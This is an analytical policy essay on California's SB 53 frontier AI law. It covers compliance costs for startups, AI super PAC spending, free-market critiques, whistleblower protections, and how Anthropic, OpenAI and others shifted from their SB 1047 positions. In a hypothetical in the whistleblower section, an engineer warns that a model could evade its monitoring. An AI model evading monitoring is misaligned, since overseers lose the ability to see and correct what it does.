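In April 2026 the same two lawyers published *The Evidence Gap*, which made their first paper look less certain. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) wrote that judges "almost never" have the data to weigh a state law's costs against its benefits. A law that imposes $2 in costs for every $1 in benefits might survive the test because its costs aren't "clearly excessive", but nobody knows whether $3 or $4 would be too much. There is also no agreed way to compare unlike things, such as economic fragmentation and better cybersecurity.

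The question had become urgent because xAI had sued Colorado the week before, partly under the dormant Commerce Clause. Ramaswamy and Perault wanted lawmakers to estimate costs, benefits and alternatives before passing an AI law, and to check every six to twelve months whether the estimates were right. They also proposed that companies report their compliance costs anonymously to the US Commerce Department and that judges receive training in cost-benefit analysis.

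These are sensible proposals, and the two lawyers acknowledged that better evidence could also help a well-designed law survive. But in 2025 they had written that many state laws imposed costs that "far outweigh local benefits". If the data are as poor as they later said, they had little basis for that claim. A lack of data also tends to help the state in court, because the challenger has to show that the burden is clearly excessive.

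SB 53 would supply only part of the evidence they want, because none of the annual reports it requires from state agencies has to measure compliance costs.

### Does compliance favour large companies?

McCune's warning about "entrenching the biggest players" rests on the idea that compliance has a large fixed cost. A company with thousands of lawyers can handle a new reporting requirement, but Perault said many of a16z's startups have no general counsel, head of policy or head of communications. At those startups, engineers or expensive outside lawyers would have to do the work.

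Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. It found that small companies' profits fell by 12% after the law, compared with less than 5% for large ones. The study supports the general claim that regulation can hurt small companies more, but it is much weaker evidence about SB 53, because the European law applies to businesses of nearly every size.

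Suppose a rule costs every company $120,000 a year. A company with $1 million in profit loses 12% of it, while one with $100 million loses 0.12%. If the rule exempts the smaller company, only the larger one pays. SB 53 works much more like a rule with that exemption.

Among companies above the $500 million threshold, the full duties are a heavier burden on the smaller ones and may slow their growth slightly. That is a different objection from the claim that the law squeezes out startups.

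SB 53 could also affect startups indirectly. The law firm Mintz (2025) told founders that the law probably did not apply to them, but expected customers and investors to start asking for similar safeguards. A startup might have to promise a large customer that it manages AI risk, or answer questions about this before an acquisition. This would add work that the statute does not require. The amount would depend on private companies, including venture firms, which can decide how much paperwork to demand before they fund a startup.

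The patchwork argument deserves more weight. Even an exempt company has to find out that it is exempt. If a lawyer charged $20,000 to check each state's AI law, a startup operating in all 50 states would pay $1 million before doing any compliance work. But this cost depends heavily on how lawmakers write each law. Under Colorado's law, Perault said, a startup had to decide whether it was using AI in a high-risk way, which can be a difficult legal question. Under SB 53, it only has to ask whether it has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A company that has never spent tens of millions of dollars on a training run can be fairly sure it has not.

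The number of bills makes the patchwork look worse than it is. Ramaswamy and Perault counted more than 1,500 state AI bills by March 2026. But Frazier, who shares much of their concern, said the vast majority of the roughly 1,100 bills in 2025 were narrow and dealt with local matters.

### Could California lower the thresholds later?

An investor might accept all this and still oppose SB 53 because, as Chilson warned, lawmakers could later extend it to smaller companies. They can consider doing so each year, when the Department of Technology makes recommendations on the law's definitions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that more efficient training may reduce the computing power needed to build a dangerous model, which would be a reason to lower the computing threshold. The department may also propose criteria based on what models can do, and these could cover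 a small company with an unusually capable model.

The department can't make any of these changes itself. The Legislature would have to pass a new bill, and the governor could veto it. Before making its recommendations, the department must hear from industry and the open-source community, so investors would have a chance to object. The only change to the revenue threshold so far, in September 2025, raised it.

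The worry is reasonable, because lawmakers find it easier to change a number in an existing law than to write a new one. But defeating SB 53 would have given startups limited protection. A later Legislature could still have passed a law covering small developers, and after a serious accident it might have written a much harsher one.

### The super PACs

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 while the Legislature was considering SB 53. It planned to spend more than $100 million on elections. Its backers included a16z, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the AI company Perplexity and the investor Ron Conway, according to The Decoder's *Tech investors and AI firms are launching a US political network*. The network chose California as one of its first four states to focus on. Its organisers said they wanted "sensible guardrails", not deregulation.

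Meta set up its own groups. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, described two of them in *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*: Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, for elections in that state, and the American Technology Excellence Project, which would spend "tens of millions" on state politics nationwide. According to a New York Times report cited in *California's newly signed AI law*, Meta and a16z together pledged up to $200 million to two separate super PACs.

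None of these sources connects a particular donation to SB 53. McCune said a16z donated to Leading the Future because the industry had been too poorly organised to save the proposed federal freeze on state AI laws and needed to be in a better position next time. The Tech Oversight Project linked Meta's second group mainly to AB 1064, the bill on children's chatbots. It also reported that the American Innovators Network had spent more than $50,000 on over 90 digital ads aimed at California, and $40,000 on lobbying there in the first half of 2025, but it again discussed this spending in connection with AB 1064. The prospect of hostile spending may have made some legislators more cautious about SB 53, but no evidence of this has emerged.

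The closest link between the money and laws like SB 53 came in New York. Stan (2026) wrote in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that super PACs backed by OpenAI and a16z wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. (The Decoder named Brockman as the backer, not OpenAI.) One such lawmaker was Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026.

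Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million on that year's primaries. About 42%, or $21.3 million, went towards supporting or opposing Bores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarised an analysis by The Intercept. Bores, who lost in June, said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

AI super PACs had less success in the general election. The Intercept analysis, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), reported that they were changing tactics because of a bipartisan backlash. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side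 backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. That count combines the two industries, so it does not show how AI money did by itself.

### Investors who took other positions

Y Combinator appears to have made no statement of its own about SB 53. It was still a partner of the American Innovators Network in April 2026, according to one of the group's press releases, which suggests that it was at least comfortable with the network's criticism. But it does not oppose every state law that affects a national technology market. In 2026 it supported a California antitrust bill that would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products, according to Axios' *California antitrust bill to rein in Big Tech stalls* (2026). That bill covered only platforms worth at least $1 trillion with 100 million US users and would have let private parties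 sue.

Y Combinator therefore trusted a size threshold in a state law when the law was meant to help startups compete. This weakens the case that startups should fear any state regulation of national companies, although a16z may not have shared Y Combinator's view of the antitrust bill. Conway's donation to Leading the Future is also poor evidence of his views on SB 53, about which he appears to have said nothing publicly.

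A few investors supported the law. One fund, Trevi Digital Assets, registered its support with the Legislature. Mike Kubzansky, chief executive of Omidyar Network, which invests in companies and makes grants, said the bill gave companies "the clarity they need". Senator Scott Wiener's office published Kubzansky's comment in *What They Are Saying*, alongside praise from startup founders, including Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit, an AI research tool, and Darius Emrani of Scorecard, a platform for companies that build AI agents.

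These comments show that a16z did not speak for every startup, but Wiener's office chose them to persuade Newsom to sign, so they do not show what most founders thought. Founders whose companies build on other developers' models also had little to lose by supporting the bill, because SB 53 gave them no new duties and was meant to give them more information about the models they depend on.

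## Why did free-market analysts disagree about the law?

Free-market analysts usually object to new technology regulation in California, but they disagreed about SB 53. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI until August 2025, and the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, accepted the law with some reservations. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute thought its costs would outweigh its benefits. Writers at the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, objected to state regulation of AI in general.

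### Ball's comparison with other California laws

Ball had been a prominent critic of SB 1047. In early September 2025, soon after joining the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, he told Transformer that SB 53 would not ease most people's worries about AI. He doubted that requiring AI companies to disclose how they handle biological risks would make the average American trust them more. But he said this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing", especially without federal leadership on AI safety.

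Ball viewed SB 53 more favorably after Newsom signed it. In *Turning a Blind Eye*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he described the law as not very harmful and in many ways good. He counted eight AI bills that Newsom had signed that session and ranked SB 53 among the lightest.

Ball's main example of a worse law was AB 325, which regulates "common pricing algorithms". The definition includes any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. He wrote that it would cover a business whose staff put rivals' prices in a spreadsheet. Violations can bring up to three years in prison and civil penalties of up to $6 million each, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

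Ball probably overstated the danger. The clause he quoted applies when someone coerces another person into adopting a price that an algorithm recommends. The bed-and-breakfast owner in one of his examples uses software to set her own rates, so she coerces nobody in the ordinary sense. Ball pointed out that AB 325 does not define "coerce", which leaves courts some room to interpret it broadly. But even on a narrow reading, AB 325 can apply to almost any business, whereas SB 53 applies to a handful of AI developers.

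AB 853 also affects many more companies than SB 53. It bars platforms that host AI models, such as Hugging Face, from knowingly offering generative systems that lack the disclosures another California law requires, including labels on AI-made images, audio and video. From 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must let users mark recordings with their origin, as far as technically feasible. Ball liked giving users that option, but he worried about the new burden on hardware startups just as AI was creating opportunities for them.

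He thought free-market commentators had overlooked these laws because they were preoccupied with fighting the AI safety movement. He admitted that he too had written only about SB 53 in recent months, mainly because his government job had kept him from commenting on state bills until mid-August.

The comparison is a good reason for a free-market group to make opposing AB 325 a higher priority than opposing SB 53. But it does not show that SB 53 is worth having, and Ball gave few reasons in the essay for calling SB 53 good in many ways.

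### The Reason Foundation's qualified praise

The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes a fuller free-market case for the law. The AI field still lacks agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, and the foundation saw SB 53 as a way to collect the evidence lawmakers would need to write better rules. Developers could keep experimenting in the meantime, because the law sets no rigid technical requirements and doesn't require approval before release.

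The foundation also praised SB 53 for following existing national and international safety standards. This gives the law too much credit, since it only requires a large developer to describe how it approaches incorporating such standards into its framework.

The foundation was less sure that the information would be useful. It feared that the confidential summaries on internal use could become "bureaucratic sludge" because large developers would have to file them every quarter, even when nothing had changed. But quarterly filing is the default, not a fixed rule, and the law requires a summary of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use, so a quarter without an assessment may require no summary.

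A bigger weakness is that the law doesn't require the state to review developers' internal-use summaries. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports and produce an annual report on them, but for the summaries it only has to provide a way to submit them and keep them secure. If nobody there compares one quarter's summary with the last, a warning sign could go unnoticed.

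### How fast will the computing threshold age?

The Reason Foundation also expected the threshold of 10^26 operations to go out of date. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, and the foundation wrote that this efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, *t* months after the law took effect, a developer would need only 10^26 × 2^(−*t*/16) operations to match a model trained at the threshold in January 2026:

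| Date | Operations needed to match the 2026 model |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | 10^26 |
| May 2027 | 5 × 10^25 |
| September 2028 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| January 2030 | 1.25 × 10^25 |

The figure would fall to 10^25, a tenth of the threshold, in about June 2030. If efficiency doubled every eight months, the figure would reach that level in the spring of 2028. A developer could then build a model as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind in 2025 and have no duties under SB 53.

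The threshold can also cover too many developers. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will train ordinary models with over 10^26 operations, and the law will apply to developers far behind the frontier. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that critics of SB 1047 had warned that both problems would arise if the state could not add other measures to the threshold.

Correcting these two errors would move the threshold in opposite directions. If a model that can help build a biological weapon is equally dangerous in 2026 and 2030, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. But it should rise as frontier models advance if the main danger comes from abilities that no earlier model had.

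Lawmakers gave reasons for both a higher and a lower number. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to recommend a definition that applies to models "at the frontier" of AI development, which suggests a higher number. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made a point about more efficient training that suggests a lower one.

The Reason Foundation wanted states to align their definitions with national and international standards. This would probably lower California's compute threshold, because the EU's AI Act sets a default of 10^25 operations for models that pose systemic risk. A lower threshold would cover more models, which is an odd result for a think tank that praised SB 53 for staying narrow, although the revenue test would still exempt smaller developers from the heaviest duties.

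The foundation was mainly worried that states were choosing different criteria for which developers to regulate. Michigan's House Bill 4668, for example, has no computing-power threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. A developer could meet that test with a model far below California's computing-power threshold.

The foundation was unsure whether the department could persuade the Legislature to update the threshold. Lawmakers removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's scope, which makes developers safer from sudden extensions but also makes an outdated threshold more likely to stay in place.

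### The case against the law

Chilson agreed that SB 53 was less onerous than SB 1047, which he thought contained vague rules that were impossible for companies to follow. In *More on SB 53*, written shortly before the final votes, he suggested narrow fixes that would keep the bill's transparency goals. He still concluded that the bill's costs outweighed its benefits for companies of every size, because he considered the risks small and doubted the bill would do much to reduce them. He also wanted lawmakers to rewrite its definition of catastrophic risk, which he called a "fundamental mischaracterization of risk".

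The R Street Institute's criticism was less specific. Its opinion column *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* says that SB 53 could expose trade secrets and impose heavy compliance burdens, and that some people think the law penalises paperwork. The columnist then says that ChatGPT largely wrote those paragraphs, and endorses its summary.

The columnist thought government should regulate AI "as little as possible", because regulators cannot keep up with the people who build it. The columnist wrote that most of California's new AI laws were "manageable for the industry", but that new rules often stifle ideas gradually.

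Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, argued similarly against state AI regulation in general. In congressional testimony that the column quotes, he contrasted Europe's "regulate-first" approach with America's "try-first" one. This contrast is a weak argument against SB 53, because the law lets developers release models without permission.

In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Thierer called the new state rules unnecessary because every state already has laws against algorithmic practices that harm consumers. He also feared that small developers would not survive the paperwork, and noted that even a simple change to a privacy policy can cost a startup $6,000 in legal fees. But consumer protection law does not generally require developers to publish their safety tests, and SB 53 requires no paperwork from startups that build on other companies' models.

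Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute criticised New York's RAISE Act for "checking boxes over achieving actual beneficial outcomes", according to Reason, the Reason Foundation's magazine. He objected that the act added reasonableness standards and record-keeping to its requirements for safety protocols and independent audits. SB 53 requires no audits and has no general reasonableness standard, so only part of his criticism would apply to it. But his worry about box-checking resembles the Reason Foundation's fear of routine filings.

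### What the analysts assumed

Ball and Chilson disagreed partly because Ball compared SB 53 with the other laws California was passing, while Chilson compared it with having no law. Both views could be right, since SB 53 could be among the mildest of the eight laws and still have burdens that outweigh its benefits.

Chilson's conclusion depends on how likely and how severe AI disasters are, and he gave no figures for either. Suppose compliance costs $40 million a year in total, the illustrative figure used earlier for ten large developers. To justify that cost on financial grounds alone, SB 53 would have to reduce the expected damage from disasters by at least $40 million a year. The reduction in risk this requires depends on the size of the disaster:

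- If a disaster would cause $1 billion in damage, roughly the law's own minimum, its annual probability would have to fall by 4 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from published documents.
- If a disaster would cause $100 billion in damage, a fall of 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500, would be enough.

Someone who takes very large disasters seriously can therefore support SB 53 even if they agree with Chilson that it does little to reduce the risk. Counting lives lost would make the law easier to justify, though counting the time it takes from engineers' other work would make it harder.

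The Reason Foundation also valued the information as a guide to future legislation, a benefit that depends on lawmakers using it well. The foundation hoped they would write more responsive rules, but warned that they might turn to "heavier tools" if the reports became a formality.

Chilson expected California to keep extending its rules, eventually covering large companies that customise other developers' frontier models if such customisation became common. Someone who agrees with him would expect lawmakers to use the evidence from SB 53 mostly to make the next law.

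Ball and the R Street columnist both worried about the combined burden of many laws, but drew different lessons. The columnist treated even manageable laws as part of the problem. Ball wrote that no comparable consumer technology in modern history had faced so much regulation so early, and concluded that critics should focus on the worst laws.

### Could a whistleblower claim stop a layoff?

Chilson objected in most detail to the whistleblower rules, which he thought had received too little scrutiny. Lawmakers had already narrowed these rules before he wrote, so his claims apply to essentially the text that Newsom signed. He cautioned that he was not a labour lawyer.

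Chilson called the rules a "layoff shield". An employee who has reported a risk and then faces dismissal can sue for retaliation and ask for an injunction, a court order that blocks the dismissal while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is "reasonable cause" to believe a violation has occurred, a lower standard than the employee must meet to win the case. The order stays in force during an appeal. Chilson argued that an employee with hardly any evidence could therefore delay a dismissal for months and put heavy pressure on the company to settle.

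Chilson described the procedure correctly but exaggerated how easily an employee could use it. He thought "reasonable cause" would be easy to show because the law contains vague terms such as "loss of control" and "deceptive techniques". Those terms matter only indirectly, because the violation in such a case is retaliation. The employee must show reasonable cause to believe that the company punished her for a protected report. Chilson wanted lawmakers to require initial evidence of a link between the report and the dismissal, but a court could hardly find reasonable cause without such evidence.

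Suppose a developer plans to lay off 200 people, including a security engineer who told her manager two weeks earlier that a model could evade its monitoring. She would have little basis for an injunction if the company chose the names before her warning, or closed her whole department. If it added her name the day after the warning, she would have a good basis, and the law is meant to block such dismissals. The rules are easiest to abuse when the timing is unclear. An engineer who expects to lose her job could report a weak concern to create a claim, and the company might have to keep her until a court had examined the evidence.

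Two details make this kind of abuse more plausible. SB 53 lets a company fire an employee for unrelated conduct even while a temporary injunction is in force, but that exception may not cover layoffs, which usually have nothing to do with anyone's conduct. The act also lets courts award legal fees to employees who win, but not to companies that win. Chilson suggested making employees post a bond or pay the company's fees in bad-faith cases, and allowing a faster appeal. Those changes would have addressed the problem without removing the protection.

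However, California's general whistleblower law already allowed injunctions and reversed the burden of proof, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. If these remedies amount to a layoff shield, employees in every industry already had one when they reported illegal acts. SB 53 extends the remedies to reports of catastrophic danger where no law has been broken.

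How many people this helps depends on who counts as a "covered employee", the law's term for staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. The institute thought courts might limit the term to a few members of a safety team or extend it to anyone with some responsibility for information security. The text gives the broad reading some support, because the whistleblower chapter has a separate definition of a critical safety incident that includes theft of model weights that damages only property. Even on that reading, the rules apply only at the few companies that train frontier models.

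### A paper trail for lawsuits

Chilson also objected to the anonymous reporting channel, because large developers must share employees' reports and their own responses with their directors every quarter. He called this a "discovery goldmine". Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit when each side can demand documents from the other. If shareholders sued after an accident, they could request these records and argue that the directors had known about the danger and failed to act. Chilson predicted that companies would comply superficially to protect themselves from lawsuits, and that safety would not improve.

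The law does create such records and does not shield them from discovery. It exempts employees' reports from public records requests, but that exemption covers the state's copies and would not stop a court from ordering a company to produce its own. Nothing in the act waives the confidentiality of a company's communications with its lawyers, so the ordinary rules should still apply. Chilson wanted explicit protection for the reports and summaries, and wanted most of them to go to an audit or ethics committee instead of the full board.

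The Institute for Law & AI counted the same quarterly updates among the law's strengths, because they give directors an accurate picture of employees' concerns and let them check whether the channel works. The records create legal risk for directors mainly if the directors ignore a serious warning. Since the law's fines are small, the threat of a shareholder lawsuit may do more than the fines to make a large company act. Chilson's stronger argument is that managers who expect a hostile lawyer to read their responses will write them cautiously, so the board may learn less.

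### Did existing law already protect whistleblowers?

The trade associations thought California needed no special rules for AI whistleblowers. In their joint letter of September 2025, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet argued that existing law already covered AI and was clear, because it protects people who report illegal acts. They considered SB 53's "specific and substantial danger" test too subjective, particularly in research, where people may disagree about which actions are risky.

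That clear line leaves a gap because, as the working group Newsom appointed had noted, releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy may be risky without being illegal. SB 53 partly closes the gap by making it illegal for large developers to break their published frameworks, so California's general whistleblower law now protects any employee who reports such a breach to the authorities. The associations were right that the new rules overlap with the old ones for these reports, but only the new rules protect a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

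The two other laws they cited do little to fill the gap. Section 6310 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report unsafe working conditions, but the danger from a released model is mostly to people outside the workplace. The whistleblower section of the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act mainly protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud, although the associations described the act as protecting reports of dangers to public health and safety. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies in 2025.

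### The criticism that the protections are too weak

Other critics wanted stronger rules. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the secure internal channel and the duty to post employees' rights in the workplace, but found the protections inadequate overall.

The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, which protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. SB 53 leaves out contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, regretted the later changes.

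However, the Public Press was wrong to suggest that SB 53 usually protects employees only after harm has occurred. It relied on the law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve death or injury. That list helps determine which employees are covered, but a separate provision sets out what they can report. They can report dangers that have not yet caused harm, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe the dangers exist.

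Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law does not require such proof. Its standard is "reasonable cause", which the Institute for Law & AI said generally favours whistleblowers.

But Rosenberg had a point about the size of the danger. An engineer who fears that a model will kill or seriously injure 40 people cannot rely on the catastrophic-risk protection unless she also expects more than $1 billion in damage. The institute feared that employees would stay silent because they could not tell whether a danger was large enough to qualify, while Chilson expected employees to exploit similarly vague terms.

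The institute's prediction seems more likely for most employees. An engineer has to decide in advance whether a court would find her belief reasonable, and she may damage her career in a small industry if she is wrong. A company that faces a weak claim may have to pay legal costs and keep one employee for some months.

Other gaps also favour companies. If an employee uses the anonymous channel in good faith but without reasonable cause, and the company identifies and punishes her, she has no retaliation claim under the new rules. The law does not explicitly forbid the company to look for her. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for failing to publish a required document, although the employee can also sue for damages.

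Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, shared part of Chilson's concern. He told the Public Press that if the law protected too many people, many more might use it unfairly against companies. He said Encode had tried to balance public protection against the labs' interest in their trade secrets.

Whistleblowers also need someone in government who understands what they report. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* cites a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative in which every frontier lab employee who responded had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer a whistleblower group's survey may be unusually distrustful, but their doubts are understandable, since officials may have to judge whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

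The Attorney General's office has said it is hiring an AI expert. That may not be enough if a report describes a serious danger but no violation. In that case, the Institute for Law & AI found, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene.

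## Who changed position after SB 1047, and why?

SB 53 met far less resistance than SB 1047. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition to SB 1047 in 2024. For SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed nine opponents, four of which would have dropped their opposition if the bill were amended. The two counts are only roughly comparable, because the second comes from a single hearing late in the process. Most of the parties that went quiet never explained why, so the best evidence is how their 2024 objections compare with what lawmakers left out in 2025.

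### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic rejected SB 1047 before giving it qualified approval. In a "support if amended" letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July 2024, the company wrote that it did not support the bill in its current form (Anthropic, 2024). Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, called this "California's polite way of saying oppose" in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), a podcast from the week of the veto.

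Anthropic objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement. The July version of SB 1047 let the state sue a developer over an inadequate safety plan even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic thought nobody yet knew enough to set a standard for such plans. Its leaders had spent months writing its Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

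Anthropic wanted each company to publish a safety plan of its own design. Under its proposal, the state could penalise a company for failing to publish or follow the plan, or for lying about it, and could step in if a catastrophe was imminent. If a catastrophe happened and flaws in the plan materially contributed to it, the company would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a laptop maker has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help.

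Lawmakers adopted part of this proposal in August. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It still worried that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that a state agency would set binding rules for auditors. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* said Anthropic had come out in support of the bill. That is too strong, because Anthropic listed pros and cons for Newsom and did not ask him to sign.

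SB 53 is closer to what Anthropic requested in July 2024 than the final SB 1047 was:

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | Final SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement over the content of a safety plan before harm occurs | Partly met: court orders still possible | Met |
| 15 days to report incidents | Not met: 72 hours | Met, except for imminent danger |
| No whistleblower rules for contractors | Not met | Met |
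| No customer checks by cloud companies | Not met | Met |
| No new state agency for frontier models | Partly met: a new board instead | Met |
| Liability when a poor plan contributes to a catastrophe | Largely met | Not met |

Anthropic called liability the core of its proposal. In the August letter, it listed three essential elements of any law on frontier models: transparency, incentives that make safety plans effective, and as little collateral damage as possible. It warned that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. SB 53 does not penalize a company for having a weak plan if the company follows it.

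Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025 even though it lacked something the company had called essential a year earlier, and its letter of support did not mention the omission. Anthropic may have decided that an incomplete law was better than another veto. In June 2026 it returned to its 2024 position, complaining that transparency was not sufficient.

### OpenAI's formal opposition

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 outright, but a year later Jason Kwon, who had signed its letter against the bill, wrote that the company "did not oppose SB53". In that letter, sent to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security. It said that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that states competing for the same few specialists would spread them too thin. It also warned of a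 patchwork of state laws and of engineers leaving California.

OpenAI accepted that states could regulate narrower problems, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. It also named three federal bills it supported, which it said would back the US AI Safety Institute, give researchers better access to computing power and improve AI education. None of those aims would have required a developer to test a model for catastrophic risk.

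Kwon proposed no amendments to SB 1047. In *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, the blogger thezvi challenged OpenAI to say whether it would support an identical bill in Congress. He argued that if it would not, its real objection was not that a state, rather than Congress, would be regulating AI.

### The investors' campaign and the threat of jail

Trade groups for the largest companies opposed SB 1047 from the time Wiener introduced it in February 2024, but investors and startups became vocal only around the end of spring, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. By then the Senate had passed the bill 32–1. Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders signed a letter warning that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech", according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation*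 (2024). *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported that Y Combinator also wrote to the chairs of two Assembly committees in June.

The campaign's most disputed claim was that developers could go to prison. At the time, the bill required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, which critical harms a model might reasonably cause and how far their precautions might fall short. Y Combinator wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". On 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) called this "categorically false" because perjury requires knowingly lying under oath.

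Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had claimed, more carefully, that the bill would create criminal liability "in some cases". In its reply of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that executives would have to make difficult judgements about unlikely disasters and might be prosecuted for leaving one out. It said their lawyers would therefore tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative.

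An executive who certified in good faith that a model could not help anyone build a biological weapon would not have committed perjury if a terrorist later used it to build one. She might have if she had seen test results showing that the model could help. Y Combinator's claim was therefore false. The a16z version was accurate, but it gave founders little idea of how narrow the risk was. Anthropic had also asked lawmakers to drop the references to perjury. Lawmakers removed the threat of prison before the final votes, and the California Chamber of Commerce acknowledged on 23 August that recent amendments had addressed the problem.

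Wiener and a16z also disagreed about startups. Wiener wrote that the bill did not apply to them because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. a16z answered that several startups it had funded had raised well over $100 million for training. The bill could have covered a few well-funded startups, since it had no revenue test, but a startup that raises $100 million may not spend that much on one model. a16z also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would have to comply. The final bill largely addressed this complaint by covering fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

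### Other companies and business groups

Meta objected to SB 1047 mainly because it develops open models, whose weights anyone can download. In June 2024, Meta vice president Rob Sherman told Wiener that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and placed "unrealistic obligations" on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. ThePrint reported that Google also sent Wiener a letter of concern.

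Elon Musk supported SB 1047 in August 2024, although xAI would have had to comply with it. Pluribus News counted him and Anthropic as exceptions to the industry's hostility. Musk's support surprised Ball because Musk generally dislikes regulation, and Ball agreed that a grudge against OpenAI partly explained it.

The business groups wanted SB 1047 defeated. Chamber of Progress already opposed it when the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed it in spring 2024. Its *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* argued that the bill was harder on startups that train their own frontier models than on companies that adapt existing ones. On 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom to veto the bill. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), it called the requirements premature and feared that they would deter small businesses from using open models.

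### What Ball and Li objected to

Ball thought SB 1047 relied on terms that nobody could apply to frontier models. The bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, but in 2024 there was little agreement on what careful development involved, and it was unclear when a model had "materially enabled" a harm that a person carried out. He could not see how the most capable models of the next few years could be open under the bill. He also complained that its supporters had refused to change its core provisions until very late.

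On the same podcast, however, Ball said he would keep the bill's transparency about safety plans, whistleblower protection at frontier labs and possibly audits of those plans, preferably in a federal law. SB 53 as enacted contains the first two, which Ball had supported since at least October 2024. His view had therefore changed much less than the bill had when he called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices" in an interview with TechCrunch.

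Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed SB 1047 in a Fortune commentary in early August 2024. Business groups welcomed it, and CalChamber (2024) cited a Fortune commentary by "a renowned computer scientist" among that week's new opposition. Kevin Frazier said on a podcast that Li worried the bill would treat academics and nonprofits as developers if they fine-tuned an open model enough. To count as developers under SB 53, they would have to use more than 10^26 operations of their own, which few if any universities could afford.

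### The positions side by side

| Party | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Support if amended", letter of 23 July 2024; benefits "likely" outweigh costs, letter of 21 August | Endorsed, 8 September 2025 | Towards support |
| OpenAI | Opposed, letter of 21 August 2024 | No registered position; sought exemptions, letter of 11 August 2025 | Less opposed |
| Meta | Objected, letter of June 2024 | No registered position; "a step in that direction", September 2025 | Less opposed |
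| Google | Objected, letter to Wiener, 2024 | None known | Silent |
| Elon Musk and xAI | Musk in favour, August 2024 | None known | Silent |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed, letter of 2 August 2024 | Criticised in public, autumn 2025; not registered | Same view, less active |
| Y Combinator | Opposed, letter of June 2024 | None of its own known; partner in a critical lobbying group | Quieter |
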